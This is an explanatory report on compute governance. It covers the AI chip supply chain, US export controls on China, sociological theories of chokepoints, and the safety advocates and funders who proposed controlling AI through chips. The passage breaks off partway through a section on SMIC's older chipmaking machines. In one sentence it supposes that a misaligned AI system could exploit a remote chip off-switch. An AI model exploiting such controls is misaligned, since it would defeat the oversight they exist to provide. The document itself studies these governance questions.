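# Chipmakers, chip factories and cloud providers as points of control over AI: what safety advocates proposed and who holds the power

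## How AI chips are made, sold and rented, and what makes a firm hard to go round

Compute governance means using control over computing power ("compute"), or information about it, to shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Nearly all the compute that trains and runs AI systems comes from specialised chips, which pass through very few companies before reaching an AI developer. ASML in the Netherlands builds chipmaking machines that no other firm sells, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips, Nvidia in California designs the largest share of them, and a handful of American cloud companies own most of them. From the late 2010s, researchers, funders and campaigners worried about catastrophic risks from AI (safety advocates) proposed using these companies' positions to make AI development visible and, if need be, to stop it. Meanwhile, governments, especially the American government,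 have used the same positions for national security, and the companies have their own commercial interests.

AI computation is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Each operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, while the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it can do per second. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can in theory do about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format long standard for training. At that speed, one H100 would take roughly 3,200 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. A hundred thousand of them would take 12 days, or about a month at 40% of full speed, which is closer to what developers achieve.

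*AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, adds up different kinds of chip using "H100-equivalents". A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million. These are theoretical speeds, and most of Epoch's sales estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so the shares below show little more than orders of magnitude.

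### From the lithography machine to the finished chip

A chip factory prints circuits onto silicon wafers with light. The most advanced factories use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, in which a laser turns droplets of tin into a plasma that emits light of very short wavelength, and mirrors direct that light onto the wafer. Shorter wavelengths allow finer lines, and so more transistors on each chip. ASML is the only company that sells these machines. The substitute is the older deep-ultraviolet machine, which ASML, Nikon and Canon all sell. A factory can use one to print finer lines by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, uses this method because export restrictions prevent it from buying EUV machines.

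TSMC is a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. Counterpoint Research put TSMC's share of the pure-foundry market at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72% a year before, with Samsung at 6% and SMIC at 5%. TrendForce put TSMC's share at 72.5% in the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Zeng (2026), of the market-research firm IDC, expected 44% for the year, using a wider definition of the industry that includes companies making their own chips. All three figures cover every sort of chip, including those in phones and cars. TSMC's hold on the most advanced chips, the ones that matter to AI, is stronger than these figures suggest.

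TSMC does have rivals in making the most advanced chips. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) noted that Intel and Samsung both brought chips from the newest "2-nanometre" generation to market in early 2026, before TSMC's first such device. But those were the companies' own processors for laptops and phones. Making large AI chips for outside customers in volume is harder, and Counterpoint still named Samsung's yield (the proportion of chips that work) as the obstacle to winning advanced orders.

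Besides the processor, an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed the processor data quickly enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. Advanced packaging joins the memory and the processor on a shared base. TSMC also leads in packaging, with a method called CoWoS, for which Zeng reported a monthly capacity of 125,000 wafers. Intel and specialist packaging firms offer alternatives, but a designer usually has to rework a chip to use them.

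### Nvidia and the chips that compete with it

Nvidia designs its chips and owns none of the factories. Estimates of its share vary with what people count. Koh (2026), in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, gives "around 80%" of high-end data-centre chips, citing industry estimates whose basis is not clear. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) gives about three-fifths of AI computing power. Much of the gap probably comes down to Google, whose chips mostly went into its own data centres and so never appeared in a count of sales. The infographic site Voronoi includes them in its figures for the last quarter of 2025, from which the smaller percentages below follow:

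| Designer | Compute shipped (H100-equivalents) | Share | Who gets the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% | Clouds, AI developers, governments |
| Google (TPU) | 976,000 | 22% | Google and its cloud customers; outside buyers from 2026 |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% | General sale |
| Amazon (Trainium) | 221,000 | 5% | Amazon and its cloud customers |
| Huawei (Ascend) | 132,000 | 3% | Mainly Chinese customers |

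Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, the American firm that helps Google design its TPUs, doubled its shipments of the chips between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is about twice Google's figure in the table, which is from three quarters earlier.

Software makes it harder to switch away from Nvidia. Nvidia's CUDA platform is a toolkit of ready-made code for programming its chips, and a company that builds on CUDA ends up with code tied to Nvidia hardware. As Koh points out, this makes switching a nuisance even when a rival's chip is cheaper or faster. Using other chips is still possible. Google trains its largest models on TPUs, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses both Google's and Amazon's chips.

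Firms further up the supply chain are harder to go round. A buyer who switches from Nvidia to AMD, Google or Amazon still depends on TSMC, which makes the main AI processors for all four. The four also draw on the same limited supply of advanced processor, memory and packaging capacity, and Epoch AI keeps a dataset on how much of the world's total each consumes. A designer that left TSMC for Samsung or Intel would still depend on ASML, whose machines those factories also use.

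Huawei is trying to be the exception. American export controls cut it off from TSMC, and it now relies on Chinese factories. Its position against Nvidia in China depends on the measure. Tom's Hardware put Nvidia's share of chips delivered in China at less than 60% and Huawei's at nearly 20%, or about 812,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia during the previous year as China's leading source of rated computing power, after Nvidia's official exports there paused. Koh reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. But Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's own data centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, had only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

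### Who owns the chips and who rents them

Server makers build the finished chips into racks, most of which go to hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held about a quarter of the world total, mostly in TPUs. Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or any computing they rent abroad.

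All five except Meta rent out some of their chips, which makes them hyperscale clouds. A developer rents thousands of chips for months or years without taking possession of them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In December 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud CoreWeave. Anthropic was using about 1.2 million, rented mainly from Google and Amazon.

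Cloud computing is concentrated in a few firms, but none of them is as hard to go round as ASML. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of spending on cloud infrastructure of all kinds in the second quarter of 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*). A developer turned away by one of them could go to another, or to a smaller firm, if that provider had spare capacity. In the third quarter, Google's share was three percentage points higher than a year earlier and Amazon's was three points lower, and SpaceX and Anthropic entered the top ten providers for the first time (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). SpaceX now rents computing to Anthropic and Google, which are also its competitors in AI. A refusal by one provider would therefore be an inconvenience, but a developer would find it very hard to survive if someone organised all of them to refuse at once.

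### Export licences and the foreign direct product rule

The US government has usually been the organiser, and its main instrument is the export licence, which is government permission to sell a controlled product abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled goods defined by technical measures, such as a chip's processing speed. A company must apply for a licence before shipping a listed item to a restricted country or to a customer on BIS's blacklist. BIS may grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, so a licence requirement becomes a ban only if officials refuse every application. Whatever they decide, officials learn from the application who is buying what.

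Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, so a law that covered only goods leaving the United States would miss many of them. The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad if they are the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, and nearly every chip designer uses American design software. So when a Taiwanese foundry makes an advanced chip for a Chinese company that BIS has blacklisted, it may need an American licence, even though neither company is American and the chip never enters the United States. BIS writes separate versions of the rule, each limited to specific products and to specific destinations or customers. Foreign firms mostly comply, because otherwise they risk fines and the loss of the American equipment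 they need to keep running.

### Callon's scallops

Market share is a rough guide to how hard a firm is to go round, but it doesn't show how a firm, or anyone else, gets into that position and stays there. The French sociologist Michel Callon called such a position an "obligatory passage point", one that others must go through to reach their own goals. He developed the idea in *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (1986), a study of three marine biologists who wanted to save the scallops of St Brieuc Bay in Brittany.

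The biologists had seen Japanese scallop farmers hang nets in the sea for larvae to attach to and grow on, protected from predators. In the 1970s, as scallop stocks in Brittany shrank, they proposed trying the method there. Callon divides what they did into four stages, which can overlap.

1. They defined the problem (Callon's word is "problematisation"). Fishermen wanted a future income, other scientists wanted knowledge about a neglected species, and the scallops, as Callon deliberately puts it, wanted to survive. The biologists argued that all of them first needed the answer to one question, whether the local species attaches itself to anything as a larva, and that their own research programme was the way to get it.
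2. They locked the others into the roles this plan gave them ("interessement"), which meant weakening each party's ties to anyone who might pull it elsewhere. For the larvae the device was physical: fine-meshed bags that kept off starfish, currents and dredges. With the fishermen's representatives it was meetings, and graphs of the falling stock.
3. They got the others to accept those roles ("enrolment"). The biologists tried different depths and materials until enough larvae attached. Fellow scientists accepted the result on condition that the biologists credited earlier work. The fishermen's delegates agreed without any discussion.
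4. They spoke for everyone ("mobilisation"). At a meeting in Brest in November 1974, a small number of larvae stood for all the scallops in the bay and a few delegates for all the fishermen, with the three biologists as spokesmen for the lot.

The enrolment then failed. In later years the nets came up empty, and one Christmas Eve a crowd of fishermen dredged the protected area where the first batch of young scallops was growing, despite what their delegates had agreed to. Colleagues and funders began to doubt the project. Callon asks whether the attachment of larvae was still an obligatory passage point, and his general answer is that such a position lasts only while the others keep playing their parts.

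Some of this applies directly to chips. CUDA works much like the biologists' bags, because it weakens a programmer's ties to every other supplier. Huawei's push to build its own chips is an example of a customer refusing the role that someone else assigned it. But TSMC can turn down an order, whereas the biologists could persuade people but had nothing to withhold from them. A chokepoint is a position whose holder can cut others off, and a person can become an obligatory passage point without holding one. Safety advocates own no chip factories, so they are much closer to the biologists' position than to TSMC's.

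### Watching and cutting off

Callon's account barely covers states. The standard reference on their role is *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Farrell and Newman. They start by observing that global economic networks tend to grow lopsided. New members join the hub that already has the most connections, which makes it more useful and harder to leave unless everyone else leaves too. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency or profit, and governments later find other uses for them.

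Farrell and Newman identify two such uses. In the "panopticon effect", a state collects the information that passes through the hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. The "chokepoint effect" is a state's power to limit or penalise others' use of the hub. To do either, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to give the order. Where hubs are spread across several countries, those countries have to act together.

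Their two main cases show why both conditions matter. SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, has its headquarters near Brussels and had about 11,000 member institutions by 2016. The United States and its European allies could watch the traffic and expel members, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could watch because American law allowed the government to demand data from the big American companies, but it could not cut another country off because no American institution had the power to order it.

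Farrell and Newman's argument only partly fits chips. They studied finance and the internet in detail but offered only anecdotal evidence about supply chains. CUDA is a hub in their sense, since it gains value as more programmers use it. ASML's power comes instead from technology that nobody else has brought to market, and it might erode differently. Farrell and Newman's point about jurisdiction fits better. Nvidia and the five big hyperscalers are American companies under American law. TSMC and ASML answer to the governments of Taiwan and the Netherlands, but the US government reaches them through the foreign direct product rule, their need for American parts and customers, and diplomacy. Farrell and Newman also accept that hubs can lose their position in the long run. They mention that Germany tried to hasten this before the First World War by putting its effort into wireless, because Britain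 controlled the undersea telegraph cables.

### Three questions for each position

Taken together, the two theories suggest three things to ask about any firm or checkpoint in the chain.

Whether users can get round a firm depends on the time and cost of replacing it, as well as its market share. A developer can replace one cloud with another in months if there is capacity, while replacing ASML would take many years, if anyone managed it. It also depends on how users respond. Callon's fishermen and the German wireless engineers both looked for another way once the existing one stopped suiting them.

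Farrell and Newman's condition is that a government must have the legal power to order the firm to refuse customers or report on them. This is separate from the firm's technical ability to cut somebody off. An order to report also requires the firm to have the relevant information. A cloud provider can report on a customer only if it knows who the customer is, and a chipmaker may not know where a chip went after it was sold.

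A government might block a sale of chips to hold back a rival's military or to keep anyone from training a dangerous model, and a firm might support the block because it hurts a competitor. The shipment stops in each case, so the way to tell these purposes apart is to look at who asked for the rule, what reasons they gave, and which sales they still allowed. Callon's rule was to describe every party to a dispute in the same terms and judge none of them in advance, which is a sensible way to treat safety advocates, companies and security officials here.

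## Why safety advocates turned to computing power, and how they sought allies

Safety advocates could not order a chipmaker to refuse a customer, so they had to persuade people who could. They argued that computing power is the part of AI development that a government can most easily see, count and withhold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument most fully. The paper has nineteen authors, including five from OpenAI, four from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, a research group in Oxford) and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning.

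Governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than how it is developed. Sastry and colleagues think this would not be enough for the most capable AI, partly because a trained model is a file that can be stolen or leaked. Running a copy takes fairly little computing power, and copies can spread to people regulators will never find. The damage may also not depend on how widely a model is deployed, since one user who obtains the design of a new pathogen can send it to everybody else. So a government that wants to prevent the worst harms has to monitor developers while they build models, and the practical way to do that is to track the resources they need.

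AI developers need data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Between 2010 and 2023, the compute used for notable models doubled about every six months, a 350-million-fold increase. Developers pay for the increase because of "scaling laws", the observed pattern that a model's errors fall predictably as it gets more compute and data.

### Four properties, tested

The paper rates each input, and the finished model, on four properties that would make it governable. The ratings are the authors' own judgements.

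| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large computing clusters are detectable because of their size. By one estimate, 20,000 H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the largest sites built since then draw many times that. Sites this large need permits and power contracts, and they are visible in satellite images, although a determined government could put one underground at some expense. Regulators can use the images to decide where to look, but most large data centres do ordinary computing, and finding out what the chips are doing takes the operator's cooperation.

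"Excludable" means that whoever has the chips can keep others from using them, if necessary by unplugging them. Nobody can do that with an algorithm once someone has published it. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Nvidia can refuse to sell its chips, but it loses the power to exclude once it sells them, because the buyer then decides who uses them and can pass them on to a smuggler. A cloud company keeps its chips and can cut a customer off at any time, so excludability is much stronger for rented compute than for sold compute.

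Compute is quantifiable in the sense that anyone can work out a cluster's capacity by counting its chips and multiplying by their speed. The compute that went into a particular model is harder to measure because it depends on how the developer used the chips, and in 2024 the methods for measuring it were not fully standardised. Neither number measures how dangerous a model is. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human expert, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Researchers also stripped the safety features from Llama 2 Chat, a Meta model that anyone could download, with $200 and a single chip. Counting operations is therefore a reasonable way to pick out the largest general-purpose models, but it works poorly for finding small dangerous ones.

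As evidence of concentration, the paper cites ASML's monopoly, TSMC's share of roughly 90% of outsourced chip production at the most advanced sizes in 2020, and Nvidia's share of over 90% of data-centre graphics processors. The Nvidia figure excludes Google's TPUs; the late-2025 count that includes them puts Nvidia's share at about two-thirds. Concentration is probably also the least durable of the four properties, because using it to cut off customers gives them a reason to build a replacement. The authors call this "decoupling" and accept that it could end with a separate supply chain that nobody outside China can govern.

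### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues sort the possible uses into three capacities and sketch four mechanisms for each.

Visibility means knowing who is building what. A government could estimate this from public information about data centres, or require cloud companies and developers to report large training runs. More ambitiously, governments could keep an international register of AI chips, or monitor how the chips are used, through methods that confirm compliance and reveal nothing else.

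Allocation means changing who gets compute. Subsidies could go to universities, to poorer countries or to research on defences against AI misuse, and several governments could pool their chips in one joint project. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024), a shorter summary by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, explains that a government could also buy a large reserve of compute and release or withhold it to speed AI up or slow it down, much as a central bank manages the money supply.

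Several proposals would use chips or cloud services to stop people who break the rules. One is a chip that can exchange data quickly with only a limited number of others, so that a buyer could not join thousands of them into a cluster for training. Another is a chip that stops working, or slows down, unless a regulator renews its digital licence. A third would require several parties to approve a large training run with cryptographic keys, much as permissive action links prevent one person from arming a nuclear weapon alone. The proposal closest to existing practice is for cloud providers to withhold large amounts of compute from customers who haven't passed a safety audit. Ideally, under this proposal, regulators would set those conditions, because cloud providers earn money by accepting customers.

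The twelve mechanisms are options, and the authors disagree about which ones anyone should adopt. Some of the mechanisms need hardware that did not exist in 2024.

### The limits and dangers the authors named

Algorithms improve every year, so reaching a given level of ability takes fewer operations, and better chips reduce the price of each operation. Compute governance therefore cannot control any particular capability indefinitely. But each generation of the most advanced models still needs more compute than the last, so the few developers building them remain visible.

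How much this matters depends on which danger one fears. Someone worried about the first system to reach a dangerous new level can use compute to find the handful of companies that might build it. For someone worried that any competent group will eventually be able to design a pathogen, governing compute only delays the danger. The authors accept this, and conclude that society should use that time, and the compute it can govern, to build defences against what people might do with the rest. They also mention that developers could spread training across many smaller sites, which was inefficient in 2024 but would make training harder to detect if the methods improved.

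The dangers they list are more political. Reports on computing could expose private information and trade secrets, and collecting them in one place would attract spies. Companies might capture the regulator and use it against competitors. A government could use its authority over such an important resource to suppress dissent. A remote off-switch is itself a security hole that criminals or even a misaligned AI system could exploit.

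Their proposed guardrails include leaving small-scale and consumer computing alone, using controls only where acting after the harm would be too late, reviewing the rules at least once a year, and writing limits on officials' powers into law. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of advanced chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. They also say that a run of 10^26 operations, the size at which a 2023 American executive order required developers to report, would cost at least $100 million in rented compute. This understates the cost, because their calculation is for GPT-4, which was a fifth of that size. The same assumptions give about $520 million for the full amount. At either price, no private individual would come near a run of that size.

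The paper has OpenAI authors, which is an obvious reason for doubt, since a leading AI company might like rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Heim and colleagues raise this concern themselves and call the suspicion "healthy".

### How the idea developed, 2018 to 2023

Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang as one of the first to draw attention to compute's role in governing AI. Hwang, who then ran an AI ethics programme at Harvard and MIT, published *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* in 2018. He complained that people writing about AI's effects on society mentioned the growth in computing power and then moved on. His paper looked at how chip designs and supply chains might influence how AI developed and where people could use it.

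The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University in Washington, turned this into advice for governments. Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence agencies' research arm, founded it in 2019. In *AI Chips* (2020), CSET's Saif Khan and Alexander Mann explained that older chips use so much more electricity and time than new ones that training a leading model on them is impractical. Khan and other colleagues later mapped the supply chain country by country.

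Khan and Carrick Flynn had already argued in 2020 that if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands refused to sell China chipmaking machines, China would have to keep importing its best chips, and that democracies could then withhold those chips from particular users, such as the Chinese military.

In autumn 2021 Lennart Heim published *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the effective altruism movement's forum. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many rank an AI catastrophe among the world's most important problems. Heim argued that compute is governable because it takes up space, uses a lot of energy and comes from a concentrated supply chain. CSET had mostly written about rivalry between states, whereas Heim wanted to keep compute from developers anywhere who neglected safety.

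In March 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, described how inspectors might check whether developers were following a rule on large training runs. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model), he proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and an inspector would check that the snapshots matched it. Governments would also have to track chip sales, because otherwise a developer could train on chips that inspectors didn't know about.

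### Grants and fellowships

These ideas had a rich patron. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, and it has close ties to effective altruism. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported these grants:

| Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose |
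|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | $55 million | Before its 2019 launch | Setting up the centre |
| CSET | $42 million | 2021 | Further funding |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Nearly $3 million | 2022 | The first group of fellows |
| RAND Corporation | $5.5 million | April 2023 | Risks from advanced AI |
| RAND Corporation | $10 million | May 2023 | Biosecurity |

RAND is an old and influential think tank, and Matheny, who had become its chief executive in 2022, could spend both of its grants at his discretion. For comparison, five of the largest technology companies spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022 (Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). That sum is not directly comparable to CSET's funding, which paid for several years of research on many subjects, but the comparison shows that Open Philanthropy was operating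 on the scale of an industry.

Horizon pays the salaries of technology specialists who work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks for a year or more, which a 1970 law allows non-profits to do. In autumn 2023 three of the senators leading on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting a plan to license AI developers. Other current or former fellows worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025) counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It also reported that Good Ventures, the couple's other foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

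Critics objected to the fellowships' conflicts of interest and likely effect on policy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on matters in which their funder has an interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board. The AI researcher Deborah Raji expected attention to extinction to crowd out harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation, and expected licensing to entrench the leading companies.

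Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursues no particular policy, does not select fellows for their beliefs about AI risk and does not send them to particular offices. This is slightly at odds with an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said that the programme valued ideological diversity. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that its 2017 grant to OpenAI supported safety work and bought no shares. He added that strict rules on the most advanced models would burden the rich companies that critics accused Open Philanthropy of helping.

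The funding and placements are well documented, but it is much harder to establish whether the fellows changed policy, because senators' offices say that the senators decide. On chips, the Washington Examiner found two fellows whose profiles on Horizon's website mention export controls. One did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other researched them at BIS, which issues the licences. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and in 2025 introduced a bill to give American buyers first claim on advanced chips, but his office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to write it.

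### Who shaped the controls of October 2022?

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration stopped companies from selling China the most capable AI chips, and much of the machinery for making them, without an export licence. Seven months later, Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) named "longtermists" as key players in the decision. Longtermism is the view, common among effective altruists, that improving the distant future is one of the most important moral priorities of our time. Jacob Davis, who wrote the article, went further in a second Jacobin article, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), writing that the controls gave every sign that CSET had "carefully directed" them.

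The case rests mainly on these people's careers. In September 2020 Matheny urged a House committee to support multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment, and in 2021 and 2022 he held senior White House posts covering technology and national security. Khan, who had written much of CSET's work on chips, joined the National Security Council in April 2021. Tarun Chhabra, another former CSET fellow, also joined the council and led its work on technology. Kevin Wolf, who had run the export-control system under President Obama, joined CSET in February 2022 and that December co-wrote a Lawfare article defending the timing of the controls.

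These facts show that people with the relevant opinions held the relevant posts, which is more than critics of think tanks can usually establish. They don't show who proposed the rule, who drafted it or whose argument prevailed. Wolf's part is the weakest evidence, since he held no government post at the time and his article came after the decision.

The dates also rule out much of the network as an influence on the original rule of October 2022. RAND received its two grants in 2023, Horizon was only getting started in 2022, and Matheny had left the White House for RAND in July 2022. The Washington Examiner reports that he told RAND staff in October 2023 that their analyses had "informed new export controls", but he was probably referring to the update that BIS issued that month. He was also a chief executive talking up his organisation's work to its own employees.

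CSET's published advice differed from the policy in two ways. Khan and Flynn had wanted China to stay dependent on foreign chips, while the 2022 rule cut the whole country off from the best ones. Matheny had asked for controls with allies, and the administration went ahead without them. Members of the network also disagreed about chips. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, had received an Open Philanthropy grant in 2020, and Sastry and colleagues cite him among those who thought the controls came too early and that keeping China reliant on democracies' chips would have been wiser. The CSET alumni may have changed their minds in office, or they may have won the argument for controls but lost the argument over the details.

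People close to the movement gave a mixed response. In *[Linkpost] Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), a discussion on the effective altruists' forum, one commenter rejected Jacobin's claims that the controls had wrecked global supply chains and had failed. The commenter also denied that Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief whom Davis also blamed, was a longtermist, but agreed that CSET was a major contributor to the controls. The commenter gave no source for this, so the evidence is suggestive but thin.

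### The reasons officials gave

Officials described the policy as a matter of military power. In a speech on 16 September 2022 (Steinfeld 2025), the national security adviser Jake Sullivan said of advanced chips that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The Commerce Department's announcement referred to restricting China's ability to obtain advanced chips (quoted in *The United States Announces Export Controls*, 2023).

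The best account from the time is by Ana Swanson and Edward Wong of the New York Times, which the NZ Herald republished in October 2022. They interviewed two dozen current and former officials and industry executives. They wrote that, according to intelligence reports, China was using supercomputers and AI to develop stealth and hypersonic weapons and to try to break American codes. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had given officials practice with economic weapons and made an attack on Taiwan seem more likely. The administration spent months asking allies to join in, and acted alone when several hesitated. Nobody in the account mentions the risk that AI might escape human control.

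Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, gave the same reason in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* (2026). He expected AI to drive future military operations and wanted American forces to keep their advantage, much as they would with better radar. He also said the policy continued the work of the first Trump administration, when deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger and others stopped ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China.

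In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026), Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the White House, described how Trump's officials used the foreign direct product rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC. Biden's officials then applied the rule, previously used against one company, to certain chips for an entire country. The title of Farrell and Newman's *How the U.S. Stumbled Into Using Chips as a Weapon Against China* (2023) suggests that nobody had planned this from the start. McGuire's account, in which officials found the tool while fighting over 5G base stations, fits that reading better than Jacobin's.

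McGuire's interview also contains the best evidence for the critics, although he doesn't present it that way. He says the administration's theory was that the scaling laws would hold, so AI would improve very quickly and chips would decide who led. Some colleagues were certain of this, but he considered it a strong possibility and thought the controls were worthwhile even if the theory was wrong. In 2021, few people outside the AI companies and the community concerned with AI risk believed anything like this.

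Chhabra said something similar in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* (2025). He recalled that language models were a big focus in 2022, but that the use of chips to model nuclear weapons was the easiest thing for people to understand. The public explanation was therefore narrower than the private one. Both men were speaking years later, when the bet on scaling looked clever, and Chhabra now works for Anthropic, which supports strict controls. But their accounts agree, and the controls came out a month before ChatGPT made language models famous.

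It is therefore reasonable to infer that ideas from CSET's circle helped officials see why AI chips mattered so much. The scaling theory could have reached the White House through the CSET alumni, the AI companies or published research, and the records that would settle the question are not public. No document supports the stronger claim that CSET directed the controls, and Pottinger's role, the Huawei precedent and the intelligence reports are evidence against it. The officials who have explained their purpose wanted to stay ahead of China, which is compatible with worrying about AI catastrophe but is a different aim.

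### Who enrolled whom

The safety advocates and CSET did the first of Callon's stages, defining the problem, very well. They said that whatever a government wanted from AI, getting it depended on a small number of chips. A general and someone who feared extinction could both accept that without having to agree with each other.

The grants and fellowships resemble his second stage, the loosening of rival ties. Zwetsloot makes almost this argument in Horizon's favour, saying that offices without their own experts are at the mercy of corporate lobbyists. A Horizon fellow gives a senator another source of advice. But only CSET's part of this effort came early enough that it could have influenced the October 2022 controls.

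The comparison with the scallop biologists fits less well at the enrolment stage. Callon's fishermen had no plan of their own for restocking the bay, but American security officials had been using chip supplies against Chinese companies since before most of the compute governance literature existed. They also had legal powers that no researcher could match, and they could use the parts of the analysis they wanted and ignore the rest. Two officials, Sullivan and Estevez, spoke for the policy, and they talked about the military balance.

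Safety advocates then sought allies of their own. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) addressed Lawfare's readers, many of whom work on national security, and used the controls on chip exports to China as an early example of governments acting on compute. They also suggested a less restrictive version that would let China buy good chips that could not be connected into large clusters. In a longer paper, Sastry and colleagues cite the same controls to show that compute governance "is already happening today", but add that they do not mean to call the policy wise or effective.

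## Chipmaking machines and chip factories: ASML and TSMC

ASML and TSMC are the two companies AI developers would find hardest to do without, so they are good examples of control over compute in practice. Governments have limited ASML's sales to China since 2019 and TSMC's since 2020. China's chipmakers have kept going despite these limits, partly because engineers can do a lot with older machines and partly because the companies that run chip factories know surprisingly little about their customers.

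### Why nobody else sells an EUV machine

An EUV machine prints with light that has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of the wavelength used by the best older machines. IEEE Spectrum described a version, still in development at ASML, that fired its laser at 50,000 droplets of tin a second. Air and glass absorb light of this wavelength, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror absorbs about 30% of the light that reaches it, so less than 3% is left after ten mirrors.

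A weak light source therefore makes production uneconomical, because each exposure takes longer and the factory finishes fewer wafers an hour. ASML's target for mass production was 250 watts for a long time. Its strongest source in industrial use now produces 600 watts, and in February 2026 it validated a 1,000-watt design (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*).

The mirrors, made by the German firm Carl Zeiss, are the other great difficulty. Chinese engineers have struggled to reproduce such optics, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. Stolen drawings would help a rival, but its engineers would still have to learn how to polish the mirrors. According to TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’*, a complete machine costs about $250 million, weighs around 180 tons, and took nearly two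 decades to perfect before its commercial use in 2019.

### What SMIC can make without one

The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines are immersion machines, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print smaller patterns. They can print the "28-nanometre" generation of chips with one exposure. These names are now little more than labels, with smaller numbers for newer generations. With repeated exposures, the machines can reach 7 nanometres and in theory 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Each exposure has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres, so the extra exposures spoil some chips.

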